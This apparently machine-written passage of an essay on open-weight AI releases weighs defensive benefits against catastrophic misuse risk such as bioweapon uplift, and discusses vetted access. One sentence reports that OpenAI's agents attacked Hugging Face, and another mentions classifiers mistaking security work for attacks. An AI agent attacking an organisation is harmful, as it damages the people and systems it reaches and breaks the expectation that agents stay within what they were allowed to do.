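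Defenders can use the weights too. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the attack by OpenAI's agents. A security team can run such a model during an emergency without applying for access or having a classifier mistake its work for an attack.

Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk. That is easy to accept for most open models, which are well below the frontier, but harder for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because the harm could be enormous and the release is permanent. Giving vetted researchers the weights under controlled conditions would preserve much of the scientific benefit, but it would do less for users who want independence, since someone would still decide who gets access.
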